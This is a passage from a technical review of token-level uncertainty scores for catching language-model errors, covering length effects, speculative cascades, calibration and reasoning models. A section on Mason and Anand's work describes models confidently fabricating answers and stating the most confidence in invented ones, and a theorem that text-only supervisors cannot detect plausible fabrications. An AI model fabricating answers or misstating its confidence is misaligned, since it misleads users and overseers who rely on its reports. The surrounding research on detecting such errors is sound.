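The correction subtracts the uncertainty that a fitted line predicts for an answer's length, so the remainder shows whether the answer is more uncertain than is usual for that length. For translation, fitting the line requires no labelled examples. The researchers measured how well the scores ranked answers with the prediction-rejection ratio, which is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. On Czech to English translations by Llama 3.1 8B, with quality judged by one standard measure, the highest ratio was 0.48 before the correction and 0.58 after it. The improvement was smaller for most other combinations of model and language, and occasionally there was none.

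Length can also be a real sign of error. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, longer answers were wrong more often, presumably because harder problems need more steps. Removing all effects of length from the score would discard that information. For such tasks, Vashurin and colleagues subtract the score's trend with length but put back the trend in answer quality with length, estimated from labelled examples. On GSM8K, this improved perplexity and average entropy by 0.09 and 0.08 but left the summed score unchanged, perhaps because summing already gives longer answers higher risk scores.

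This may be why other researchers have found that averaging gives worse results. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) reports that dividing by length was harmful in nearly every setting it tested. *UMAS* (2026), which scores the output of several language-model agents working together, also got better results from unnormalised log-probabilities.

But the same experiments suggest that part of a score's success can come from length alone. In *UMAS*, counting tokens gave an AUROC of 0.66, which fell to 0.56 among answers of similar length. *U-Space* (2026) found a larger drop, from 0.69 to 0.52, which is almost chance. When length was not controlled for, counting tokens did about as well as a method trained on labelled answers.

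A score that works because of length can still catch errors through escalation if the model's long answers are wrong more often. But a program can count tokens without access to probabilities, and the link between length and error may disappear when the mix of questions changes. Anyone choosing a pooled score should therefore compare it with a simple token count and check how well it ranks answers of similar length.

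### When the marking has the same bias

The way researchers mark answers can also make a length-biased score look good at detecting errors. Many tests count an answer as correct if its words overlap enough with a reference answer. Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris". Only one of the answer's six words matches the reference, so the answer gets 0.29 on the F1 version of ROUGE-L, a common overlap measure, and a pass mark of 0.5 counts it as wrong. The summed log-probability also tends to be lower for the longer answer, so it appears to have detected an error that doesn't exist.

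Santilli, Goliński and colleagues proved in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) that this kind of shared bias distorts AUROC systematically. Random marking errors pull AUROC towards 0.5, which makes all the scores look worse but doesn't favour any of them. But marking errors that depend on answer length favour scores that depend on length in the same direction.

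Santilli and colleagues found that the way answers were marked changed which scores looked best. They tested eight scores on four question-answering datasets with four models, and marked the same answers in seven ways. When they marked answers by word overlap or by similarity of text representations, answer length was competitive with proper uncertainty scores. When another language model marked them, length came last.

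They also had people mark 450 answers, and the language-model judges agreed most closely with the human marks. These judges can introduce their own biases, particularly if the same model produces both the confidence score and the mark. Even so, older rankings of sums and averages are somewhat suspect if they used word overlap to mark the answers.

Any pooled score may be inadequate for an answer that makes many separate claims. If two of the thirty statements in a biography are false, a single number doesn't show which ones to check. *IUQ* (2026) asks short questions about each claim and computes the entropy from the tokens of the short answers, instead of pooling over the full text. This requires extra runs of the model, but a system could then send one doubtful claim for further checking and keep the rest.

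### Checking tokens as the model writes

A system that acts while the answer is being written can use each token's score directly. In the simplest version, a small model computes its distribution for the next token. If the top probability is below a threshold, a large model writes that token instead, and the small model then continues. *Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2024) calls this a token-level cascade.

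A token-by-token cascade is slow because each escalated token requires stopping the small model, running the large one once, and returning to the small one. When Narasimhan and colleagues paired T5 models with 77 million and 800 million parameters, the cascade needed 97% of the large model's time to match its quality on English to German translation. On a summarisation task, the cascade took longer than the large model alone.

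Speculative decoding saves time by having the large model check several tokens in one run. It works as follows:

1. The small model drafts a few tokens, typically about five.
2. The large model processes the whole draft at once. Because the text already exists, a single run gives the large model's distribution at every position.
3. The program goes through the draft from left to right. If the small model gave a token probability q and the large model gave it p, the program keeps the token with probability p/q, or always if p is at least q.
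4. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gave more probability than the small one did. Drafting then resumes from there.

This procedure produces text with exactly the same probabilities as the large model alone. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. The small model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40%, while the large model gives them 30% and 70%. The small model drafts "yes" 60% of the time, and the program keeps it in half of those cases, so the output is "yes" 30% of the time. The program keeps every drafted "no" and replaces every rejected "yes" with "no", so the output is "no" 40% plus 30%, or 70%, of the time.

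In plain speculative decoding, the large model checks every token however confident the small model is, so the method isn't a form of escalation. It makes the large model faster without changing its answers, so it can't benefit when the small model happens to be better.

### Speculative cascades

Narasimhan and colleagues combined the two methods. In a speculative cascade, the small model still drafts several tokens and the large model still checks them in one run, but the text no longer has to follow the large model's probabilities. At each position, a rule selects which model's distribution to follow. If it selects the small model's, the drafted token stays even where the large model would have chosen a different one.

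The simplest rule uses only the small model's uncertainty. It follows the large model when the small model's top probability is below a threshold. Because the large model has already processed the draft, better rules also use its probabilities. One follows the large model only if the large model's top probability exceeds the small model's by some amount.

Suppose the small model's top probability is 0.60 and the large model's is 0.65. A rule with a threshold of 0.9 on the small model's probability would use the large model's token. A rule that requires the large model's top probability to be higher by 0.1 would keep the small model's token, because the large model is almost as unsure. Another version also accounts for how much the two distributions differ, since larger differences lead to more rejections and more discarded text.

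The table shows each method's speedup over the large T5 model at the same quality. The tasks are English-to-German translation, single-sentence news summaries (XSum) and longer news summaries (CNN/DailyMail).

| Method | Translation | XSum | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating whole answers, by their probability | 1.55 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Token-level cascade | 1.03 | 0.93 | 1.40 |
| Speculative decoding, slightly relaxed | 1.61 | 1.10 | 1.57 |
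| Speculative cascade, small model's confidence only | 1.43 | 1.04 | 1.41 |
| Speculative cascade, both models' confidence | 1.79 | 1.17 | 1.75 |
| Speculative cascade, confidence and difference | 1.95 | 1.17 | 1.80 |

The advantage came from comparing the two models. A speculative cascade that relied only on the small model's uncertainty was slower on all three tasks than speculative decoding with a slightly relaxed check.

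In tests with newer Gemma models of 2 and 27 billion parameters, the most effective rule kept a drafted token if the large model gave it nearly as much probability as its own most likely token. The rule didn't use the small model's confidence. On seven of eight tasks, all but TriviaQA, it matched the large model's quality with fewer rejections than the alternatives, and it often exceeded that quality.

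These methods still run the large model after every few tokens, even when the small model is highly confident. If a system can send only a small share of its work to the large model, an ordinary cascade may use less compute, because it doesn't run the large model until the small one is unsure. Speculative cascades also need both models' probabilities at every position, so in practice they suit people who run the models themselves rather than customers of a commercial interface.

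### MARS: relaxing the check when the large model is unsure

In *MARS*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2026) check the small model's tokens less strictly when the large model has a low margin, because there is little to gain from rejecting a token when the large model hardly prefers its own choice. This differs from the usual use of uncertainty, where a low margin in the small model is a reason to check its work.

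The rule uses the large model's highest logit, z₁, and its second highest, z₂. If the drafted token is the large model's top token, the one with the highest logit, the program keeps it. If it ranks second, the program keeps it when z₂/z₁ is above 0.9. Otherwise the program replaces it with the top token and discards the rest of the draft. In one example from the paper, the draft contains "lovely" where the top token is "nice", and the program keeps "lovely" because the ratio is 0.911. In another, the draft contains "work" where the top token is "walk", and the program rejects "work" because the ratio is 0.728.

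The ratio of logits differs from the margin in probability or log-probability, and it can be high even when the large model has a clear preference. With logits of 20 and 18.2, the ratio is 0.91 and MARS accepts the second choice, although the first is about six times as probable. If every logit were lower by 10, the probabilities would be the same, but the ratio would be 0.82 and MARS would reject the token. Song and colleagues see this difference from probabilities as an advantage, arguing that softmax exaggerates small differences between logits. But it also means that MARS accepts some tokens that are not near-ties, so its effect on quality needs testing.

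They first added MARS to EAGLE-3, a fast form of speculative decoding that trains the small model to draft for a particular large one. Averaged over five tasks, EAGLE-3 made Qwen3-32B 3.01 times as fast as ordinary generation, and adding MARS raised this to 3.49. The speedup rose from 4.40 to 4.76 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 3.24 to 4.00 for the 8B version.

The next table shows the results of adding MARS to plain speculative decoding. Quality is the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. For Chinese-to-English translation, it is BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation.

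| Large model and task | Speed without MARS | Speed with MARS | Quality of large model alone | Quality without MARS | Quality with MARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, GSM8K | 2.15 | 2.70 | 90.1 | 89.3 | 90.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, HumanEval | 2.23 | 2.76 | 89.6 | 89.6 | 90.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, translation | 1.51 | 1.85 | 29.1 | 29.2 | 29.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GSM8K | 3.05 | 3.81 | 94.2 | 93.4 | 93.4 |
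| Llama 3.1 70B, HumanEval | 3.15 | 4.36 | 73.0 | 71.2 | 73.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, translation | 2.20 | 2.55 | 28.0 | 27.8 | 27.8 |

Speed rose by between 16% and 38%, with no clear loss of quality. Plain speculative decoding should have the same expected accuracy as the large model, yet it scored 1.8 points lower on HumanEval with Llama, which gives an idea of how much of the variation in the table is noise. Tests like these could easily miss small losses from MARS.

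Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.84 cut Qwen3-32B's translation score with EAGLE-3 from 29.8 to 26.3. Even at 0.9, the older Vicuna-13B scored 21.5, compared with 22.6 with ordinary generation. The threshold probably needs to be chosen again for each new model.

### Escalating a step, an action or a block

A system can also escalate a unit larger than a token but smaller than the whole answer, chosen to suit the task. *From Tokens to Steps* (Purohit, Narayanam and Pal, 2026) uses one step of a mathematical argument. A small model writes several versions of the next step, and the program selects the one most similar to the others. The program then computes two scores for that step. The first is the lowest log-probability of any token in the step. The second uses the model's internal attention weights to measure how strongly each token draws on the question and earlier steps. If a weighted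 combination of the two scores is too low, a large model writes the step instead.

With Qwen2.5-Math models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, this system solved 85.4% of a 500-problem set from MATH, compared with 83.0% for the large model alone. Without the attention measure, the system scored 83.2%, so the token probabilities were enough to roughly match the large model. Some of the remaining gain may come from writing several versions of each step, since the large model alone reached 84.9% with a majority vote over several answers.

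For an agent, the natural unit to score is an action, such as a search or a command to a robot. In *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026), a small model on a local device reasons about what to do and then states an action. The program computes perplexity over the action's tokens only, so the reasoning tokens aren't included in the average. The reasoning still affects the score, because too much of it can make the small model overconfident in a bad action. If perplexity is too high, a larger model in the cloud chooses the action for that step.

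*Edge-Cloud Collaborative Speech Emotion Captioning* (Xue, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that generates descriptions of a speaker's emotions from a recording. A 3-billion-parameter model drafts the description on a device simulated with two processor cores. If the highest token entropy in a block of three to seven tokens passes a threshold, the device sends the block to a 30-billion-parameter model in the cloud.

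The large model keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one that is not among its own twenty most likely. It replaces that token and discards the rest of the block. After a correction, the next block is shorter so the program can catch further problems sooner. After two blocks in a row without a correction, the blocks get longer.

The device sent only 18.2% of the drafted tokens to the cloud. On English recordings, the BLEU-1 score, which measures the overlap of single words with human descriptions, rose from 36.7 for the small model alone to 44.7 for the combined system. The large model alone scored 48.2, so the system closed about 69% of the gap between the two models. The time to produce a description fell from 40 seconds to 29 because the small model was slow on the simulated device and the cloud took over part of the work.

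The improvement over the small model doesn't prove that entropy selects the right blocks, since sending the same number of random blocks would also correct some errors. Privacy is another reason to escalate selectively. The recording never leaves the device, but the features sent with an escalated block may reveal something about the speaker or what they said.

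## How well do the scores separate right short answers from wrong ones?

Short answers avoid most of the difficulties of pooling, because the program can read the score at the one token where the model states its answer. When models answer without writing out their reasoning first, the scores usually rank right answers above wrong ones, but their AUROC ranges from barely better than chance to about 0.86.

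### Early results on calibration

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), the first large study of the question, found that the larger models tested were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions if the prompt had the right format. Adding a "none of the above" option made calibration worse.

They also tested self-verification by pairing each of a set of existing multiple-choice questions with its correct answer and with one randomly chosen wrong answer, then asking the model whether each proposed answer was true. A model with 52 billion parameters was quite well calibrated on this task. Deciding when to escalate is probably harder, because it requires catching the wrong answers the model itself chooses, and a random wrong option is often one it would never have chosen.

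These results came mainly from base models, which are trained only to predict text. Chat models are trained further, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer. The RLHF models that Kadavath and colleagues tested were very poorly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. With two options, that temperature changes a probability of 0.99 to 0.86 and leaves the order of the answers unchanged. If such a simple correction works, RLHF mostly distorted the scale of the probabilities and kept much of their information.

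### Ranking by the top probability

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) tested this on 14 chat models in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*. They told each model to reply with only the letter of its answer, and recorded the probability the model gave that letter. The questions came from five collections: ARC-Challenge (school science), HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a text), MMLU (57 school and professional subjects), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and WinoGrande (working out who a sentence refers to). They used two wordings of the prompt and asked the models almost 600,000 questions in total.

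The table shows nine of the models, with accuracy and AUROC averaged over the five collections.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC of top probability |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29% | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 7B | 41% | 0.57 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58% | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% | 0.71 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67% | 0.60 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67% | 0.76 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69% | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78% | 0.82 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 87% | 0.86 |

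The scores generally separated right answers from wrong ones better for more accurate models, with a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and AUROC across all 14 models. But there were large exceptions. SOLAR and GPT-3.5 Turbo were equally accurate, yet the top probability was a much better guide to GPT-3.5 Turbo's errors, so a developer can't infer how well the score works from how accurate the model is.

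To measure how useful the ranking was, Plaut and colleagues let the models abstain when the top probability fell below a threshold, which they chose using only 20 questions with known answers. A right answer earned one point, an abstention earned none, and a wrong answer lost two. Abstaining raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 2 to 27 points per hundred questions and GPT-4 Turbo's from 60 to 65. When a wrong answer lost only one point, GPT-4 Turbo gained almost nothing, because it made few errors and abstaining also discarded right answers.

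### Model size and task difficulty

Parameter count predicted AUROC less well than accuracy did. Among the 12 open models, the correlation between parameter count and AUROC was 0.58, presumably in part because larger models tend to be more accurate.

Guessing may explain part of the link between accuracy and AUROC. Suppose a model knows some answers and guesses the rest at random, and a score perfectly separates the known answers from the guesses. The score still can't separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones. If the model gets 28 of 100 four-option questions right, it knew 4 answers and guessed 96, of which 24 were right. The known answers rank above every wrong answer, but the lucky guesses only tie with the wrong answers and so count half, which makes AUROC (4 + 12)/28, or 0.57. For a model that gets 85 right, the same calculation gives 0.97. Real models have partial knowledge, so these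 figures are not strict limits, but they show why even a good score can have a low AUROC on a weak model.

The number of options matters for the same reason. Averaged over the models, accuracy was about the same on WinoGrande (59%) as on HellaSwag (58%), but AUROC was only 0.58 on WinoGrande, compared with 0.68 on HellaSwag. WinoGrande has two options per question and HellaSwag has four, so more of the right answers on WinoGrande would have been lucky guesses. Under the simple guessing model, the best possible AUROC is 0.65 for WinoGrande and 0.88 for HellaSwag. Plaut and colleagues suggest instead that WinoGrande was designed to trick models, and both explanations could be true. GPT-4 Turbo still reached an AUROC of 0.78 on WinoGrande, so the scores can be useful there when the model is capable enough.

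Confidence scores also separate right answers from wrong ones better in some subjects than in others. In the largest comparison of these scores, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), Tao, Dong and colleagues tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with 12,032 questions and up to ten options each. AUROC was over 10% higher in mathematics, physics, biology and health than in law, philosophy, history and psychology. Tao and colleagues attribute the difference to the structured nature of reasoning problems. Their chart shows the pattern for confidence expressed in words, and they report that it also holds for token probabilities.

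### Why good ranking can coexist with poor calibration

In tests by Plaut and colleagues, most models were overconfident. The more accurate models' scores ranked right answers above wrong ones more often, but these models were not reliably less overconfident. The correlation between accuracy and calibration error was only −0.21, which could easily be chance.

Tao and colleagues' results allow a cleaner comparison because they include six Qwen3 models both before and after post-training (the further training that turns a base model into a chat model). Each model wrote a very short explanation, the letter of its answer and a statement of its confidence. The token score was the geometric mean of the token probabilities over that whole response. Because of the explanation, this isn't a pure test of answering at once, and its tokens may dilute the information in the letter, but the setup is the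 same for both versions of each model.

| Qwen3 model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| 1.7B | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 4B | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| 8B | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 14B | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 30B-A3B | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.73 |

Post-training made calibration worse at every size, yet improved the ranking at five of the six, if only slightly for the 8B model. (The paper's text describes post-training as improving both, for token probabilities as well as for confidence in words. Its own figures for token probabilities don't support that as far as calibration goes.)

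Training can make a model overconfident and still improve how it ranks its answers if it raises nearly every probability but raises those of right answers more than those of wrong ones. Across different models, too, better calibration doesn't always come with better ranking. GPT-4.1 had an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.68, while the post-trained Qwen3-30B-A3B was far worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.27, but ranked its answers somewhat better, with an AUROC of 0.73. Someone choosing between the two by ECE for the first stage of a cascade would have picked GPT-4.1, which ranked its answers worse.

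### When nearly all the probability is on one option

Post-training can push the probabilities so high that they hardly vary. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) compared base, post-trained and reasoning models from five providers on four multiple-choice question sets, ranging from MMLU to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They restricted each model's answer to the letters A to D and used the probability of the chosen letter as the confidence score.

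Many of the post-trained models consistently put nearly all the probability on one letter, whether or not it was right. Mistral's models were an exception, and reasoning models varied by provider. Calibration error was higher on the multi-step mathematics and graduate science questions than on MMLU. Probabilities were similarly concentrated in self-verification. When Müller and colleagues asked models whether their own long answers were correct, many gave "True" a probability close to 1, almost regardless of whether the answer was right.

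ECE can hide this concentration, since it is close to zero whenever all the scores are near the model's accuracy. Müller and colleagues therefore plot the distribution of the scores next to the ECE, an easy check for anyone planning to use token probabilities to decide which answers to escalate. With scores this concentrated, a threshold of 0.85 would accept almost every answer.

They also argue that concentrated scores no longer separate right answers from wrong ones, so recalibration can't restore the separation, but this doesn't follow from the concentration alone. Suppose one answer has a probability of 0.999 and another 0.9999, with the remaining probability on a single alternative in each case. The log-probability margins are clearly different, at 6.9 and 9.2, and a temperature of 2.5 would turn the two probabilities into 0.94 and 0.98. If wrong answers tend to look like the first and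 right ones like the second, the score still ranks them well, and raising the temperature makes the difference easier to see. If differences between such high probabilities are unrelated to correctness, no temperature will help.

Müller and colleagues believe they are mostly noise. They report AUROC in their full results but chose not to use it as a criterion, and they argue mainly from calibration plots, which can't settle how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones. Plaut and colleagues' results are evidence against a general collapse, since their chat models were also overconfident, yet several had AUROCs above 0.75. But those models are older, and the degree of concentration clearly differs between model families. So the finding is a good reason to measure a particular model's AUROC before relying on its probabilities, though it is a weaker reason to give up on them.

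It also makes rounding more harmful. A program that stores probabilities to two decimal places turns both 0.999 and 0.9999 into 1.00, and AUROC counts a tie between a right answer and a wrong one as half correct, the same as random guessing. Keeping the full log-probabilities avoids this.

### Does it matter which score the system uses?

The choice among entropy, the top probability and the margin probably matters little for models that put most of their probability on one or two options. When one option has 0.95 and another has most of the rest, there are almost only two options, so the three scores rank answers in nearly the same order. Larger differences in ranking are most likely among answers so uncertain that any of the scores would flag them for checking.

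Plaut and colleagues also tried the raw logit of the chosen letter, which doesn't depend on the logits of the other options. It separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the top probability did for 10 of the 12 open models. For Llama 3 70B, AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.73.

With the prompt that Müller and colleagues settled on, the post-trained models gave the four letters 99% of the probability, so rescaling the letters' probabilities to add up to 1 changed almost nothing. The base models gave the letters only 24%, so without rescaling, a base model's score mostly reflects whether the model was about to answer in the right format.

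### Token probabilities and confidence in words

A system can also get a confidence score from the text of the answer. In the study by Tao and colleagues, the prompt told the models to state their confidence as a number from 0 to 100 and to hedge their wording when unsure. A second model, Llama 4 Maverick, then rated how certain each response sounded. The table gives the AUROC of each method for five of the 80 models.

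| Model | Accuracy | Token probability | Stated number | Rated wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25% | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45% | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 72% | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79% | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Averaged over all the models, the rated wording did better by roughly 10%. Surprisingly, it worked best on the weakest models, which are the least able to follow an instruction to hedge. Tao and colleagues found that small models often produced garbled or incomplete responses, which the rating model marked as uncertain. Many of these responses were wrong, so in those cases the method was detecting bad output.

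There may be another reason. The rating model was given the question as well as the answer, and Llama 4 Maverick answers 79% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly on its own. Its instructions were to judge only how certain the answer sounded, but it could have acted partly as a verifier, giving lower ratings to answers it identified as false. Running a large second model on every response also takes far more computation than reading a probability the first model has already computed.

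Averaging over the whole response also put token probabilities at a disadvantage, because it mixes the probabilities of the answer letter and the surrounding explanation. The researchers dropped 17% of responses on average, and up to 5,000 for Qwen3-0.6B, because they couldn't extract an answer or a confidence score.

Other comparisons favour token probabilities over stated confidence. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on a version of MMLU in African languages and in English, and found that token probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably in both. In the African languages, token probabilities had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.43, which is still very bad, compared with 0.56 for stated confidence. In English, the two had about the same ECE. Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic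 or Verbalized Confidence?*, also found that token probabilities tracked correctness better in every model they tried when the models wrote short answers without options to choose from.

The disagreement has lasted for years and may come partly from how researchers measure. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that either kind of confidence can look better depending on how the two are compared, even when the answers are the same.

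In some of these tests, asking the question several times worked better than using token probabilities or the rated wording. For Qwen3-32B, Tao and colleagues compared each response with ten more and used the share that agreed as the confidence score. This score had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.69 for token probabilities and 0.71 for the rated wording, but it required ten more runs of the model.

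### Spending a fixed checking budget

In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) measured how many errors a system would catch if it could check only 10%, 20% or 30% of its answers, which AUROC doesn't show. They put 200 questions to four open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Half of the questions had known answers, and the rest had none because they asked about invented people, papers and events, or about the future.

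Without any checking, 75.8% of the responses were acceptable, meaning the model either answered correctly or declined to answer a question that had no answer. The system then checked the responses with the highest entropy and replaced any fabrication it found with a refusal. For comparison, it did the same with the longest responses. The second column of the table gives the calculated result of random checking, assuming every check corrected any error it found.

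| Share checked | Random | Longest responses | Highest entropy | Entropy plus citation lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78.2% | 79.2% | 81.7% | 81.1% |
| 20% | 80.6% | 82.8% | 86.7% | 87.7% |
| 30% | 83.1% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 91.8% |

At the 10% budget, selecting responses by entropy raised accuracy by 5.9 points, so about 59% of the selected responses were wrong, compared with 24% of all responses. At the 30% budget, it found about three fifths of the errors. This is a useful gain for about 2.4% added to the cost of running the model. In the last column, questions about citations go to a lookup instead, because invented references had lower entropy than real ones.

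The advantage over text is less convincing. The text-only judge in the table used only response length, and Mason and Anand had balanced the test set so that correct and incorrect responses within each category had similar lengths. Length could therefore help tell them apart mainly through differences between categories. They report that no text feature they tried, alone or in combination, exceeded an AUROC of 0.70, but the budget comparison doesn't include the better text features.

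According to the paper's appendix, the headline figure for entropy, a pooled AUROC of 0.757, measures how well entropy separates questions that have answers from questions that don't. It doesn't take into account whether the model wrongly answered a geography question or properly refused a question about an invented treaty. The accuracy table is therefore better evidence for deciding which answers need further checking. The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of the effect, as one caption describes plausible fabrications as having high entropy and another describes fabricated responses as having lower entropy. In a further test on five models, including DeepSeek-V3, using only the five most likely tokens at each position, the AUROC for separating answerable from unanswerable questions ranged from 0.65 to 0.88.

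### What the impossibility result assumes

Mason and Anand also prove that a supervisor who sees only a model's text can't reliably tell honest answers from plausible inventions. They checked the proofs by computer, so the conclusions follow from the definitions, but how well they apply to real systems depends on what the definitions leave out.

The first theorem concerns a question about a 2021 study by a Dr. Yamamoto, which exists in one possible world but not in another. An honest model should state the study's conclusion if it exists and decline to answer if it doesn't. The theorem assumes that the model's probabilities depend only on the question, so they are the same in both worlds. Honesty requires the probability of answering to be above one half in the first world and the probability of declining to be above one half in the second. Both can't be true, because the two probabilities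 would add up to more than 1.

This argument gives entropy no advantage, because a model that computes the same thing in both worlds produces the same token probabilities, and so the same scores derived from them. As Mason and Anand note, distinguishing the two worlds takes information from the world itself, such as a search for the study. The assumption that the model computes the same thing in both worlds is also strict, since a model that had read the study in training would have different weights from one that hadn't, and would probably respond differently.

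The second theorem covers training and adds a supervisor whose budget is too limited to check a fabricated statement. By assumption, the supervisor sees exactly the same thing and gives the same reward whether the statement is true or false, so the model can't learn to behave differently in the two cases. This worst-case result doesn't rule out text features that are right more often than not, and Mason and Anand's own length-based judge raised accuracy from 75.8% to 87.6%.

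Their results on stated confidence show the same gap. When models were asked how confident they were, the AUROC was between 0.28 and 0.36, well below chance, because the models reported the most confidence in answers they had made up. Reversing the score would turn an AUROC of 0.28 into 0.72, so stated confidence is still informative if the reversal holds on new questions. It may not, because most of the models that Tao and colleagues tested tended to state higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones.

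The theorems' definition of text-only access excludes interfaces that return log-probabilities. But the proofs don't show that log-probabilities identify errors, so the case for using them rests on measurements like the ones above. A supervisor without log-probabilities can still ask the same question repeatedly and compare the answers.

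## Do the scores still work when the model reasons before answering?

Most of the models in the previous section answered at once or after a very short explanation. Many newer models first write out their reasoning, often in thousands of tokens. This reasoning usually settles the answer before the model states it, so the probability of the answer token mostly shows how strongly the model favors that answer after reasoning, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

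Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a pre-registered study, meaning one whose analysis is set in advance. They had planned to measure how well token probabilities matched accuracy, but their prompts told the models to reason first. They concluded that once the reasoning names an option, the probabilities are too biased for a fair test. They still reported the comparison for GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models. Token probabilities tended to be higher than the confidence the models stated in words, and were usually somewhat worse calibrated. Stated confidence could itself be badly calibrated. On logic puzzles from a law-school entrance test, GPT-4o's stated confidence averaged 86%, but it got only 36% right.

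The margin between the top two options can become very large after reasoning. In an earlier study cited in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026), Bahuguna asked models the same graduate-level science questions repeatedly. Among the answers that disagreed with the majority, the median log-probability margin was 20.5, which makes the chosen option about 800 million times as probable as the next. The models were as confident in these answers as in the majority ones. Confidence stated in words may have the same weakness, judging by the title of *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026).

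### The same model with reasoning on and off

Reasoning models usually also differ from ordinary ones in their training, so comparing two models can't isolate the effect of the reasoning. Qwen3 models avoid this problem because a setting turns their reasoning mode on or off without changing the weights. Althoubi tested the 8B and 32B versions in both modes, along with two Olmo 3 models that always reason and two Gemma 3 models without a reasoning mode. Each answered 1,171 questions eight times. The questions came from MATH-500 (500 problems from MATH), two American school mathematics contests (AIME and AMC), GPQA and MMLU-Pro.

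Althoubi then fitted a linear rule for each model on MATH-500 to predict which answers were right. The rule combined six signals: a probe that estimates whether the answer is right, answer-token entropy, answer-token log-probability, output length, agreement among the eight answers, and the number of hedging words such as "maybe". A positive weight means a higher value counts in favour of the answer. The table shows each model's weight on log-probability. It also shows how well answer-token entropy alone ranked answers, averaged over the five question sets.

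| Model | Reasoning mode | Weight on answer-token log-probability | AUROC of answer-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | on | −0.18 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | off | +0.13 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-32B | on | −0.38 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-32B | off | −0.08 | 0.52 |
| Olmo 3 7B | always on | −0.10 | 0.62 |
| Olmo 3 32B | always on | −0.25 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 3 12B | none | +0.30 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 3 27B | none | +0.21 | 0.46 |

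The weight on the answer token's log-probability was negative for all four models that reasoned, so the rule counted a more probable token as a sign of error. In Qwen3-8B, turning reasoning on changed the weight from positive to negative. In Qwen3-32B, the weight was negative in both modes, though much closer to zero with reasoning off. Althoubi's explanation is that the log-probability reflects how firmly the model's reasoning favored an answer, and that among wrong answers, a firmer leaning is worse.

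These weights are weaker evidence than they look, because each comes from a single fit with no margin of error. A weight in a joint rule also shows only what a signal adds once the other five are known. A negative weight on log-probability means that among answers that match on the other signals, such as agreement and length, the more probable ones were wrong more often. Used alone, log-probability could still rank right answers above wrong ones. According to the paper's abstract, log-probability predicts error when reasoning is on, which is a stronger claim than these weights support. The weights are still a good reason to check on labelled questions whether higher scores go with right or wrong answers before setting a threshold.

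The results for answer-token entropy are easier to interpret, and they are poor. No model's average AUROC was above 0.62, and the averages for both Gemma models were below chance. AUROC also varied widely between datasets, ranging from 0.39 on MATH-500 to 0.80 on AIME for Olmo 3 32B.

Turning reasoning off didn't make the score work, probably because the models still worked through the problems in their ordinary output. Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 1,674 tokens per question with reasoning off and 7,066 with it on. In both modes, its answer was usually fixed well before it was stated. By contrast, in the tests where the top probability reached an AUROC of 0.86, models replied with a single letter.

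Sampled-answer entropy, computed from the eight final answers, did far better. Its AUROC averaged between 0.83 and 0.88 for every model and never fell below 0.60 on any question set. This makes sense if the model's uncertainty lies mainly in which line of reasoning it follows. The method requires generating eight full answers instead of one.

Adding the other five signals to agreement did not improve AUROC on the four question sets Althoubi had not used for fitting (the average change was −0.0003). The combined rules also transferred unevenly between model families. A rule fitted on Gemma's answers ranked Olmo's answers almost as well as a rule fitted on Olmo's own answers (0.84 compared with 0.87), but its calibration error was 0.34 instead of 0.10, so a threshold chosen for one family would not have suited the other.

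### What concentrated errors mean for agreement

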